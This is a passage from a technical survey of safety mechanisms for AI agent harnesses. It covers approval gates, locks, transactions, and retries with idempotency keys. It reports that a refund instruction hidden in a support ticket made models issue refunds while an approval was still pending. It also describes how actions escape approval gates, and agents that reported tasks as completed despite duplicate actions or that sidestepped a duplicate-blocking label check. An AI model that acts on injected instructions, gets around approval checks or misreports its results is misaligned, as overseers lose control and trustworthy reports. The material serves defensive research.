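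Permission can also go out of date while the record stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release and then loses its only approval before it acts. The software and its destination haven't changed, so a version check passes and the service carries out the release. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security faults, since fixed, in three agent products. In five of the faults, an approval was still accepted after the facts behind it had changed, for instance after someone had rewritten the approved script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action that ran.

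An approval and the action it permits often sit in different systems, so a single write can't check both. When Zheng and colleagues tested this arrangement, 9.1 percent of writes were unsafe, all because somebody withdrew permission after the check. In Santos-Grueiro's remedy, the approval service issues a permit that covers one exact action, works only once and expires after a while. The service that carries out the action uses up the permit in the same step.

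A model may retry an action after the guard blocks it. One test replayed blocks where any retry would have been unsafe. Models retried 48.2 percent of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were reading from a possibly outdated copy. They retried 1.6 percent of the time when the message included the failed condition and the current value. The guard blocks these retries either way, so a clear message mostly saves time.

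### Locks

A lock lets one program at a time use a record while the others wait. Ordinary programs hold locks for milliseconds, but an agent reads a record, plans for several seconds and then writes. The developer therefore has to decide whether to hold the lock while the model plans.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compared locking each tool call with locking the whole task. Four agents worked on the same shop orders, some trying to cancel an order while others changed its address. Locking each tool call left 4.9 conflicting results per run, hardly fewer than the 5.0 without any lock, because each agent released its lock before planning. Locking the whole task prevented every conflict, but three quarters of the tasks had to wait. Even agents working on different orders delayed one another, since they shared the lock. If a purchase takes 10 seconds of planning, one lock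 allows at most six purchases a minute, which would be enough for a small office but not for a large company.

It is usually better to let the model plan without a lock and lock only the final check-and-reserve step, although sometimes the money is gone by then and the agent has to plan again. Giving each budget its own lock also helps. In Peng and Wu's tests, with 10 milliseconds of work inside each lock, throughput rose from 53 transfers a second with one lock for the whole system to 86 with a lock for each budget.

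Locks also need a time limit, because a crashed agent may never release its lock. But the harness can't easily distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one. If the limit runs out while a slow agent is still working, a second agent can take the lock, and both may write. So the final write still needs its own condition.

### Holding effects back until commit

Databases solve this problem for longer jobs with transactions, which either commit all their changes together or abort and discard them. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts transactions to agents by placing the requirements on the committed effects, so the agent's steps may vary from run to run. This is consistent with the earlier distinction between enforcement and repeatable runs.

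Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, treats reversible and irreversible effects differently. It makes reversible changes, such as a refundable booking, at once and cancels them if the transaction aborts. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails and bank transfers, and reports them to the agent as queued. Each transaction has a number and can commit only after all lower-numbered work on the same resources has finished. If that work changed something the transaction had read, Atomix aborts the transaction. With the two 300-euro payments, Atomix would release the first and abort the second, because the spending total had changed since the second agent read it.

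The researchers tested Atomix on 500 emails that should not have gone out for one of five reasons, such as a failed tool or stale information. Atomix sent none of them, and it sent all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out. A system that acts at once and tries to undo its mistakes afterwards sent 400 of the bad emails. Atomix's result depends on correct labels. When the researchers labelled email as reversible, it sent 300 of the bad emails.

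*Cordon*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), holds back a task's effects until a final check. The agent edits a private copy of its files, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon checks everything together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force at that moment. In a test the researchers designed, it stopped all 45 risky tasks, while adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five too late. Most of these tasks combined harmless-looking steps into a harmful action, such as copying a secret from a log into a chat message, so the test gives little evidence about races. But if someone withdrew an approval during the task, it would no longer count at the final check.

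Both systems have the limit that Ligatti and colleagues found for monitors that hold actions back, so an agent that needs the supplier's answer before it can continue gets only a notice that its message is queued. A tool that doesn't go through the system can also have effects that the system doesn't catch.

Atomix has a more basic limit when a transaction contains two irreversible effects, such as a payment and a confirmation email, because it has to release them one after the other. If the payment succeeds and the email then fails permanently, the transaction is half committed, and Atomix can only record this. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no program on the agent's side can prevent it. Both outside services would have to let callers prepare an action first and confirm it later, and most services don't.

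### When the outside service accepts no conditions

The owner of the purchasing assistant can't add features to a supplier's website. This matters for rules that use the supplier's numbers, such as price or stock, because only the supplier can keep those numbers from changing between the check and the purchase. The spending cap uses the office's own record of its spending, so `reserve` protects it even if the payment service has no information about the cap.

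The remaining difficulty with the office's own numbers is a payment whose outcome nobody knows. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that runs agents and tracks their use of resources, reserves the most a request could use before sending it. If the result is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the whole amount as used. Applied to the cap, this method never allows a purchase that would exceed it, though it may block one that would have fit. Peng and Wu outline a similar procedure for outside services, in which the harness also records the intended payment and labels it so that a repeated request doesn't pay twice. They leave the procedure's design and testing to future work.

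It is harder to guard against changes in the supplier's numbers. Suppose the owner allows toner only at 250 euros or less, and the price rises from 240 to 270 while the model is planning. If the supplier accepts orders with a maximum price, the order works like a conditional write and fails safely. If the assistant can only click "Buy" on a web page, it may pay 270 euros even if it checked the price just before clicking. Jiang and colleagues propose two browser features to reduce this risk. One would briefly freeze part of a page. The other would let an agent attach a condition to a click, so that the browser clicks only if the condition still holds. Browsers don't currently offer either as a general feature, and both would guard only against changes in what the page shows. The supplier's server could still charge a price that the page hasn't displayed yet.

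If a service can't support the guarantee, Peng and Wu advise either not deploying the agent or openly stating a weaker guarantee. In the toner example, the owner couldn't promise that the assistant never pays more than 250 euros, but could promise that it re-checks the price within a fraction of a second of buying and that the prepaid card limits the day's losses to 500 euros.

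## Approval gates when actions run in parallel

A conditional write stops a payment based on old information, but a gate can stop only actions that wait for it. The third of the six premises requires every effect to go through the guard and wait for its verdict. This is hardest to arrange when a person gives the verdict, because they may take hours to answer while the harness has other actions ready to run. Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026) tests what widely used agent software does with those other actions.

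### How an effect gets out during the pause

Suppose the purchasing assistant's model finds toner for 240 euros and puts two tool calls into one reply. One pays the supplier, and the other sends an email accepting the supplier's quote. The owner requires approval for payments above 200 euros but has no approval rule for emails. The harness starts the two calls side by side, each on its own branch:

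1. The payment's branch reaches the approval rule, records a request for a decision and pauses.
2. The email's branch has no such rule, so it sends the email, and the mail server accepts it.
3. Neither branch can go any further, so the harness ends the step and returns control to the office's program, which displays the approval request.
4. The person clicks "No", and the harness drops the payment.
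5. The supplier reads the acceptance, ships the toner and sends a bill.

Khan calls this a sibling leak, because the effect comes from a sibling of the paused branch. A faster answer would not have helped, since the email left before the approval request appeared on the screen. Khan demonstrated the leak with a real web request in LangGraph, a popular framework (a ready-made library for building a harness). The web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the test program's rejection. Khan also varied the pause from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each length, and the effect came during the pause in every run.

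Unlike the race condition in GE's alarm software, the sibling leak follows the same sequence of events on every run, so a developer can find it with a single test that includes a second action.

### Tests without a model

Khan first tested the frameworks with fixed scripts in place of a model, so that any fault had to come from the framework. The test covered LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The leak appeared in all five frameworks that had a gate before the tool runs. The sixth, CrewAI, had no such gate in the version tested, because human review came only after the tool had run.

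Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions escape. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval gate and one to three steps with effects. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds. All steps that are ready run in the current round, and the next round starts when they have all finished.

| Position of the effect | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same round as the gate | 577 of 577 |
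| On another branch, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

Pausing at an approval gate prevents the next round from starting but doesn't stop the current one. A developer can therefore predict leaks past the gate by checking a diagram of the workflow for effects in the same round as the gate.

The last row of the table shows that an approval rule placed in front of an action did hold that action back. The frameworks did not meet the wider expectation that nothing else of consequence happens while the person is deciding. Khan argues that the features' names and documentation encourage this expectation. A framework's developers could answer that the owner asked for approval of payments, not emails, and got it. Both positions are reasonable, but the person who clicked "No" to the toner probably thought they were refusing the whole purchase, not just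 the payment.

### How often models write such plans

A leak, in which a consequential action runs while an approval is pending, can happen only if the model puts that action in the same step as something else. Khan gave four models three tasks (a clean-up, a transfer and an off-boarding), 100 times each, and recorded whether they put the consequential call in the same reply as a harmless look-up. A LangGraph workflow then ran the consequential action on one branch while another branch waited for approval.

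| Model | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
| All four | 215 of 1,200 |

Every parallel plan led to a leak. GPT-4o's parallel plans also leaked every time in LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300). But Khan put the approval request on one branch of the workflow and the consequential action on another, which made these leaks certain. The figure of 215 therefore measures how often these models wrote a parallel plan, not how often an action with its own approval rule escapes approval.

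The figure also comes from older models and from tasks that Khan chose because they tended to produce such plans. Across a wider set of ten tasks, GPT-4o wrote a parallel plan in 14 percent of the runs that called the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. The rates varied greatly between tasks. GPT-4o wrote parallel plans in 75 percent of the clean-up runs and none of the transfer runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them in 34 percent of the transfer runs.

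The rate can also depend on which company runs the model. Llama 3.3 almost never wrote a parallel plan when Khan reached it through one service, but did so in 8 percent of runs through another, and in 90 percent of the clean-up runs that called the tool. When Khan removed the consequential tool and left two harmless look-ups, Llama still never called both in one reply through the first service, so the low rate there was not a sign of caution. An owner who measures this rate and then changes service would have to measure it again.

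The rate was much lower on more ordinary work. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a test suite in which a model handles customer service for a shop and an airline, and recorded 431 replies with tool calls. About one in seven contained several calls, nearly all of them look-ups. In 71 replies the model proposed changes that would need approval, and none of these replies also contained a look-up. Claude always made its changes one at a time, while GPT-4o put two or more into 9 of its 52 replies that proposed changes.

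But when a job plainly consisted of two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o put both into one reply in all 500 of Khan's runs (five jobs, 100 runs each). Such jobs aren't rare. In τ-bench's reference answers, 60 of the 165 shop and airline tasks need at least two changes, though many of these changes may depend on each other and have to run in order.

### How much the leak matters

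The benchmark suggests that an action seldom runs while another awaits approval, because models usually gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. Public bug reports also support this. Khan found 13 reports of approvals, resumptions or cancellations going wrong in these frameworks. Five concerned parallel approvals, but none of those described an action that ran while somebody was deciding. Khan argues that a user may never learn that the action ran before the rejection, which is possible but isn't evidence that this happened.

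Khan thinks the severity of the harm should decide, as it does for safety interlocks on machinery. Some models tend to act one step at a time, but the framework doesn't enforce this, and text planted in a model's input can make it propose several actions at once. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and ran four models on it 100 times each. GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside look-ups in 95 runs, Llama 3.3 in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds were issued during the approval pause.

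A single possible plan that leaks breaks the guarantee, whatever the rate. The rate does matter to an owner deciding how soon to act, and the agent's list of tools is a better guide to it than an average over benchmarks. An agent that can only look things up and issue refunds has little that could leak while a refund is pending. The purchasing assistant can pay and send email, and buying something often requires both, so it resembles the jobs in which GPT-4o acted in parallel every time.

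### Three ways to arrange the waiting

Khan argues that a framework's designer has only three options if two assumptions hold. The first assumption is that the branches of a step can take effect independently. The second is that a gate pauses only its own branch, and that the person's decision can't arrive until the step has ended.

When a step contains both an email and a payment that needs approval, the email can be sent before the payment is approved or rejected unless something holds it back. If the framework's own schedule does this, effects no longer run in parallel while an approval is pending. Otherwise, a component outside the schedule must hold the email back, and every effect needs that component's permission before it happens.

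Khan classifies the possible designs here and doesn't present the result as an impossibility theorem. The list is necessarily complete because the third option covers whatever the first two leave out. The argument also doesn't show that the extra component must be a separate program, since a framework could have one built in. It is useful because it rules out a tempting combination, in which a framework lets effects run freely in parallel, pauses only the gated branch and still promises that nothing happens until the person answers.

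Running effects one at a time causes less delay than it may seem. Look-ups can still run in parallel because they change nothing, and they made up nearly all of the parallel calls in τ-bench. But an effect awaiting approval can hold up unrelated ones. If the person answers the toner request the next morning, a meeting reminder may sit in the queue all night. τ-bench's own agent takes a blunter approach, keeping only the first tool call in each reply and discarding the rest.

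Some harnesses already order their work this way. Joshi describes a common design in which look-ups start while the model is still writing its reply, but changes and anything that needs approval wait. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that runs calls in parallel only after they have passed its permission checks and any confirmation. When a person refuses a call, the harness also sends the model an instruction not to try the same thing by other means. This may help, but only if the model complies.

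### What the frameworks do now

LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, also offers an approval feature built on LangGraph. The feature has two modes, according to LangChain's guide *Human-in-the-loop*, as in use in November 2026. In the default mode, it inspects the model's whole reply before any tool runs and puts every call that needs approval into one request. The email accepting the toner quote would wait along with the payment, so the leak can't occur within a reply. However, a slow tool that needs no approval can't start until the person has answered, as LangChain acknowledged in the notes to a code change.

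In the newer mode, each call that needs approval waits for its own answer and the others run right away, so the email would go out as before. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. An owner who relies on the current default could therefore lose its protection by upgrading, even without changing any code. To keep it, the owner would have to choose the older mode explicitly or add an approval rule for emails.

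Strands Agents, a toolkit from AWS, documents the same behaviour as a rule: "All tools running concurrently will execute." So a pause holds back only the tool that requested it. LangGraph itself still lets developers build parallel branches that pause separately, the arrangement Khan tested. Its maintainers' request for a general barrier was still open in July 2026. The leak has become easier to avoid in LangChain's ready-made agents, but it is increasingly treated as intended behaviour in the frameworks.

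LangChain's guide also describes how a tool can run after a person has rejected the call. A developer can attach a condition that decides whether a call needs approval, and the software evaluates it again after the person answers. If the condition is then false, the software runs the tool regardless of the answer. Suppose the office requires approval for every purchase once the day's spending has passed 300 euros. At 17:00 the office has spent 400, and the assistant asks to buy paper for 50. The person says no the next morning, when `spent_today` is back at zero. The condition is now false, so the assistant buys the paper. LangChain warns developers that the condition must give the same result both times. A condition based only on the payment amount meets this requirement, but one that depends on the time or a running total may not.

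### Approved work that never happens

Approval requests can also get lost when several tools pause at once. In January 2026 the LangGraph user jamesheavey reported in *ToolNode doesn't collect all interrupts from parallel tool execution* that the component that runs tools was missing some of these requests. Khan reports that the maintainers closed three bugs in the handling of parallel requests that month. LangChain now advises developers to label each answer with the ID of its request, so that a "yes" can't reach the wrong action.

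Newer software still loses approvals. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, and recent versions of several frameworks. In one test, the agent proposed to cancel two orders and a person approved both. When both approvals reached Google's Agent Development Kit in one message, the kit carried out only one cancellation, in all three tasks and with all three models. When the approvals arrived separately, it carried out both.

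CrewAI had a similar fault. After certain pauses in parallel workflows, it recorded the approval but never put the approved step back on its schedule, so 336 of 672 approved actions didn't run. None of the 672 rejected actions ran. When the researchers repaired a copy of the code to keep track of the unfinished step, all 672 approved actions ran.

A lost approval violates transparency, Ray's requirement that a gate let acceptable actions through, although it doesn't break the spending cap. It can also do harm when the approved action was a precaution. If the owner approves cancelling two mistaken orders and the harness cancels only one, the office pays for the other while its records show that somebody dealt with both.

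Deng and colleagues' results don't show whether the sibling leak persists in the newer versions. When they replayed the pairs of cancellations in LangGraph and OpenAI Agents SDK, none were lost or leaked, but both cancellations in each pair needed approval. A test for the leak has to pair an action that needs approval with one that doesn't.

They also examined published workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting online services. In 4 of the 59 they could compare fairly, the protected action went ahead after the person clicked "Reject". Three of these did not check the person's response before sending a customer a message, queuing a video or publishing a post. The fourth took the correct path for a rejection but then wrote "Approved" into the record. All four had a visible approval step, so an inspector who only checked that the step existed would have passed them.

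Approval gates can also fail when a person changes their mind. In a banking test with the framework Agno, a person approved a transfer, then sent a follow-up message that withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer. In all four such cases, with each of the models, Agno carried out the first transfer before it processed the message. The gate acted on the earlier approval even though the newer decision was in the conversation.

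### SoundGate

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, takes the third of the options above. It is a small program that runs separately from the framework. The developer wraps each tool that has effects in about twenty lines of code, which send the proposed action to SoundGate and carry it out only if the reply is "release". SoundGate decides in a fixed order:

```
submit(run, action, needs_approval):
    if the run is stopped:                      refuse
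    if this run already released the action:    refuse
    if a person rejected the action:            refuse
    if needs_approval:                          hold until a person decides
    otherwise:                                  release
```

The first two tests cover stopped runs and actions that a framework repeats when it resumes, and the other three cover approvals. The framework may still start a sibling action during a pause, but that action has to wait at SoundGate. Look-ups don't go through SoundGate, so they continue as usual.

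In Khan's 1,200 live runs, no action leaked with SoundGate in place, but some of that improvement comes from a label. The consequential action had no approval step on its own branch in the runs without SoundGate, whereas it was labeled `needs_approval` in the runs with SoundGate. If the label had been missing, the last line of the rules would have released the action during the pause. In the toner example, SoundGate would hold the email only if the owner had marked emails as needing approval. LangGraph held back all 363 effects behind a gate on their own branch, so an ordinary approval step before the email would probably have worked as well.

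The comparison is therefore good evidence for putting every consequential action behind an approval rule, but weaker evidence for moving the gate outside the framework. An outside gate has other advantages. It can serve several frameworks, updating a framework can't change the gate's rules, and the gate still recognises a rejected action if the framework submits it again. It also adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench conversations with immediate approval, SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent submitted and took about a millisecond for each.

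### What Khan proved about SoundGate and what Khan tested

Khan wrote a simplified mathematical model of SoundGate's core, the part that keeps the lists and gives the verdicts. The proofs are about this model, and tests connect it to the actual program.

| Object | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model, one request at a time | Computer-checked proof | The rules always hold |
| Model, up to 4 runs with 3 actions each, in any order | Search of every reachable state | 74.8 million states, no violation |
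| Model, any number of runs and actions | Computer-checked proof | The rules always hold |
| Program, two threads using it at once | Every possible ordering in three small tests | No failure |
| Program compared with the model | 12 million random operations | Same verdicts and records throughout |

The first three rows cover orderings that testing could easily miss. The test in the last row found no mismatch between program and model in 12 million operations, so the mismatch rate for similar operations is below about one in 4 million at 95 percent confidence. Differences are still possible, but frequent ones are unlikely. Khan supplies one of the two things Anderson asked for, a proof about a model, for a very small core, and gives good evidence for the other, that the real program matches the model.

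Khan also found and corrected two faults in SoundGate's core, whose rules fit on a few lines. In an early version, an agent could resubmit an action that was on hold, this time labelled as needing no approval. SoundGate released the action but left the old request on its list, so a later approval released it again. Random testing exposed this fault. The search of the model's states then showed that a late rejection could mark an action as both released and rejected. Since a program this small had two such faults, the approval code inside a full framework, which also has to schedule branches and save its progress, probably has some too.

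The proofs don't cover the programming language's standard library, the network connection or the disk that stores the log. Khan tested the connection by sending the program 180,000 malformed messages, and none caused a release. If SoundGate stops running, the wrapped tools don't run, so a crash delays the toner but doesn't let an unapproved payment through.

### The tools that nobody wrapped

All of this applies only to actions that reach SoundGate. If the developer wraps the payment tool but forgets the email tool, emails go out unchecked and no error appears. Khan's proofs assume complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the gate.

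The model can also bypass the approval gate by accident. In 117 of 1,000 runs in one of Khan's experiments, Llama 3.3 called tools that didn't exist, such as `create_replenishment_order`. Most harnesses would presumably return an error. But if a harness passes unknown names to a general-purpose tool that tries to carry them out, the order could go through by a path that has no gate.

Khan offers a program that searches the code for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls that the software builds while running. Restricting the tools through the operating system can work better. On Linux, Khan confined them so that the only network address they could reach was SoundGate's, and an unwrapped tool that tried to contact any other address got an error. The developer will therefore notice a forgotten wrapper when the tool fails, for example the first time the assistant tries to send an email.

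A payment tool confined this way can reach only SoundGate and not the payment service, so a real office would need another program to pass on released payments, and that program would become part of the guard. Network rules also don't stop effects that travel through shared files, such as an order saved to a folder that another program empties every hour. Khan used separate rules to block file access and communication between programs on the same computer, and showed that a tool could still write to its own folder. Whoever installs SoundGate has to work out which of these channels each tool needs, and check again whenever someone adds a tool.

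## Retries and actions that happen twice

SoundGate releases each action once, but it has no control over the request after that. The payment tool behind it may send a request to the payment service, get no answer and send it again. The fourth of the six premises is that each allowed action takes effect at most once, which depends on the tool, the network and the service as much as on the gate.

### What a timeout leaves open

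Suppose the assistant asks a payment service to send a supplier 150 euros, and the harness stops waiting for a reply after 30 seconds. The network may have lost the request, and no payment was made. The service may have made the payment, but the network lost the reply. Or the request may still be in a queue at the service, which will make the payment in a few minutes. The harness gets the same timeout in all three cases.

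Engineers distinguish three guarantees about how many times a system performs an action. At-most-once execution means the action happens once or not at all, which a harness can achieve by never retrying. At-least-once execution means it happens one or more times, which requires retrying until a response arrives. Exactly-once execution means it happens once, so a payment is neither missed nor duplicated. At-most-once execution is enough for the spending cap, but the office also has to pay its suppliers, so its owner wants exactly-once execution.

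*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists what a program can do while the outcome of a payment is unknown. Sending the request again may pay the supplier twice, and carrying on as if the payment had worked may leave the supplier unpaid. Asking for a refund may claim back money that the office never paid. Waiting avoids all three mistakes but leaves the order unsettled. Databases that lose contact in the middle of a transaction run a recovery protocol to find out what happened. An outside service usually runs no such protocol with its callers, so the outcome stays unknown until the service provides a way to resolve it.

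### Why checking before a retry is not enough

Checking the service's list of payments, and paying again only if the first payment isn't there, can't guarantee exactly-once execution while the first request may still be in flight. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*

Suppose the payment request times out at time t₀. In the lost world, the request never runs. In the late world, it runs at t₀ + δ. Consider any procedure that chooses its next step from what the harness can observe. It may read the list any number of times and wait between readings. Suppose that in the lost world this procedure always gets the supplier paid within a time T of the timeout.

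1. In the lost world the first request never pays, so the procedure must send a second one, no later than t₀ + T.
2. If δ is greater than T, the first request hasn't run by then in the late world either. Every reading of the list has given the same answer in both worlds.
3. The procedure therefore sends the second request in the late world too, and the service pays.
4. At t₀ + δ the first request runs, and the service pays again.

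Random choices don't help, because a procedure that draws the same random numbers in both worlds still does the same thing in both. (Li states the condition as δ > T + λ, where λ is the delay before a payment shows up in the list. This is slightly more cautious than the argument needs.)

With the 150 euros and a procedure that checks for two minutes before paying again, the two worlds look like this:

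| Time | Event | Paid in the lost world | Paid in the late world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The payment times out | 0 | 0 |
| 10:02 | The list of payments is still empty | 0 | 0 |
| 10:02 | The assistant pays again | 150 | 150 |
| 10:05 | The first request runs, if it still exists | 150 | 300 |

Checking for ten minutes would be long enough for this delay, but not for a delay of eleven minutes. Never retrying the payment would prevent the duplicate, but would leave the supplier unpaid if the first request had been lost. A person who sees only the same list can do no better than the program.

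The proof allows one exception for a harness that only checks. If the service promises that no request runs more than Δ after the timeout, the harness can wait for Δ + λ, read the list once and trust the answer. If Δ is 60 seconds and λ, the list's lag, is 120 seconds, the wait is three minutes. But Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

### Why idempotency keys are enough

An idempotency key is a label sent with a request so that the service carries out the request only once, even if it arrives several times. Li's second proof assumes that the service acts on each key at most once, answers repeats with the original result, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The harness sends the payment with a key and resends it with the same key until the service acknowledges it.

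The supplier gets paid at most once because every copy of the request carries the same key, including a delayed original and any copy the network makes. The harness also keeps retrying until it receives an acknowledgement, so the supplier gets paid at least once, provided the service eventually answers. If the service never answers, the supplier still won't have been paid twice, but the harness can't confirm whether the payment went through.

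The harness doesn't need to know which of the three cases it is in. The table shows the total paid after a single retry at 10:02:

| What happened to the first request | Retry without a key | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost it | 150 | 150 |
| The service paid at 10:00, but the reply was lost | 300 | 150 |
| The service gets to it at 10:05 | 300 | 150 |

In the last row, the service makes the payment at 10:02, when it processes the retry. When it processes the original request at 10:05, the key has already been used, so it does not pay again.

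Services keep keys for only a limited time, so a safe retry can become a second payment if it waits too long for approval. The payment company Stripe may remove keys once they are 24 hours old, and then treats a reused key as a new request. According to Chargebee's *Idempotent requests*, that billing service recognises repeats for only 30 minutes. Suppose a payment times out at 17:00, the harness asks a person whether to retry, and the person says yes at 9:00 the next morning. Stripe would still recognise the key, but Chargebee's window would have closed.

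*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns this reasoning into a test for any single retry. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. An empty list of payments satisfies neither condition, even if the retry turns out well.

### What models do when a request fails

Li tested how agents behave in these situations, using six simulated services for things like billing, email and software deployment. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, in a minimal harness and in three commercial ones. In most runs Li injected one of twelve faults, and a hidden ledger recorded every action that really took effect. The instructions asked for each action to happen exactly once. These are the results for the six strongest models:

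| What happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The action took effect, but the service reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| The request ran 90 seconds after it was sent | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

After a lost reply, the strong models nearly always checked the service's records, found the action there and did not repeat it. The two weaker models repeated it in 18 percent of such runs. The strong models were careful partly because a sentence in the instructions told them to act exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults where a check could show whether the action had already happened, mostly because of the weaker models, and from 58 to 71 percent on late requests.

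The same checking failed when the request was late, as expected from the proof. In 123 runs the agent waited at least a minute before trying again, but all 123 still ended in a duplicate. In nearly all of these, the records lagged by two or three minutes, and the agent counted that lag from the error message. With a two-minute lag, an action that runs at 90 seconds appears at 210, so an agent that looks after 120 seconds still finds nothing. Only about 1 percent of the 84 runs in which the agent never repeated the request had a duplicate. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of duplicates on late requests, 25 percent, and in one recorded run it handed the problem to a human operator instead of posting an announcement again.

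Li then made one change, letting every write that isn't naturally safe to repeat accept a key. Four models attached keys in 98 percent of the faulty runs without being told to, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. Agents retried late requests with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

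Waiting before checking was slower and less reliable than having the harness attach keys. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking got 84 percent of runs right, and the average task took 50 minutes. A harness that attached keys got 94 percent right, and the average task took a minute and a half.

All these rates apply only after a fault has occurred, and Li doesn't measure how often faults occur in real services. If a late request affected one write in a thousand, a 56 percent rate would mean about one duplicate in 1,800 writes. That may be tolerable for calendar invitations, but it is too many to support a guarantee about payments.

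Two protections made things worse. The first, a layer below the model that automatically repeated failed tool requests, cut the share of runs with no missing or repeated action from 72 to 50 percent, because it turned every lost reply into a duplicate action before the model saw anything. The second layer told the model that it would check before allowing any retry. GPT-6 Sol then turned to the human operator in 3 percent of late-request runs instead of 12, and its duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent, because the layer couldn't detect requests still in flight either.

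The owner wouldn't learn about most of these duplicates from the assistant. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate.

### Tools that answer late, act in part or act twice

The same tool call can give different results even though the tool's code is fixed, because the result depends on the state of the network and the service. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) defines an atomic tool as one whose reply always matches what it did. Many tools aren't atomic, but most harnesses treat them as if they were.

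Delayed reads are one reason actions happen twice. Large services keep several copies of their data and may answer from one that is out of date. Li looked at runs in which the reply was lost and the agent checked before repeating anything. Duplicates occurred in 0.8 percent of these runs when the records were up to date and in 13.4 percent when they lagged. Among the strongest models, actions with no record to check were duplicated less often (13 percent) than actions with a record (28 to 31 percent). The agents trusted the record when there was one, but asked the operator in 87 percent of the runs without one.

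A check therefore needs to be able to answer "unknown" as well as yes or no. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that returns "unknown" when the evidence is unclear and repeats an action only on a definite no. The wrapper also attaches keys, but they acknowledge that duplicates can still occur within a short window when a service doesn't accept keys.

A batch request can stop partway through. In Li's simulated database, a request to insert four rows could time out after inserting two. Repeating the whole request would duplicate those two rows, and treating it as done would lose the other two, so the agent has to check each row. It must also check the contents, since a record may exist with half its fields missing. For an order of ten items, a single idempotency key is safe only if the service can resume the order where it stopped. Otherwise each item needs its own key.

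Double delivery is harder to notice because the caller gets an ordinary success message. Networks and message queues that guarantee at-least-once delivery sometimes deliver a request twice. In Li's main comparison, eight of the nine models had almost the same duplicate rate under this fault, 74 or 75 percent. The outcome depended on whether the action accepted a key or was safe to repeat anyway. Better reasoning can't help, because only a key in the first request prevents the duplicate.

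Many tools don't accept keys, and a harness often can't find out whether a particular tool does. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that outside companies offer through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting tools to agents. The standard lets a company mark a tool as safe to repeat, but the marking has no place for a key or a way to look up an earlier request. A tool can still list a key among its arguments, but developers have to check each tool to find out.

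### When the retry is a new request

The proof about keys assumes that the harness repeats the same request, but a model that writes its own retry may change the key, the arguments or both.

In *RetryBench*, Liu and colleagues tested whether models choose the right key for a retry. They gave models a timeout, an empty reading, a full explanation of how keys work and the original key, and sometimes added a second key that wouldn't protect the retry. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of three related OpenAI models, used the right key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string". When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10 cases, retried with the wrong one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. The other two models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The task and its arguments were fixed, so the experiment shows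 only that a label can lead some models to the wrong key.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recordings of agents that write short programs to operate simulated apps. They injected no faults, because the agents' own programs often crashed halfway, after some actions had taken effect. In 70.6 percent of 1,897 such crashes, the agent rewrote the program and issued those actions again. Many of these repeats were harmless, but 30 of the 143 cases they examined more closely left lasting harm. From these, they estimate that about a quarter of all such recoveries do. Two thirds of the harmful cases were duplicates. For example, one model repeatedly saved the same address under new names. Most recordings come from older models, and nearly all the confirmed cases involve one shopping app, so current agents may do better or worse.

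The researchers also had a small open model label each of its own actions, and blocked actions with repeated labels. This had no measurable benefit in 17 trials. When the software reported a label conflict, the model used a new label.

The harness could instead compute the key from the request. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combine the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a time slot. This key doesn't depend on the model's memory, but it changes if the model orders the paper for 149.90 euros instead of 150. It can also block a second, identical order that the office wants. Trofimov and Novikov tested keys based on contents against the recordings. The keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases. In 30 cases, they would also have blocked actions that the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had emptied.

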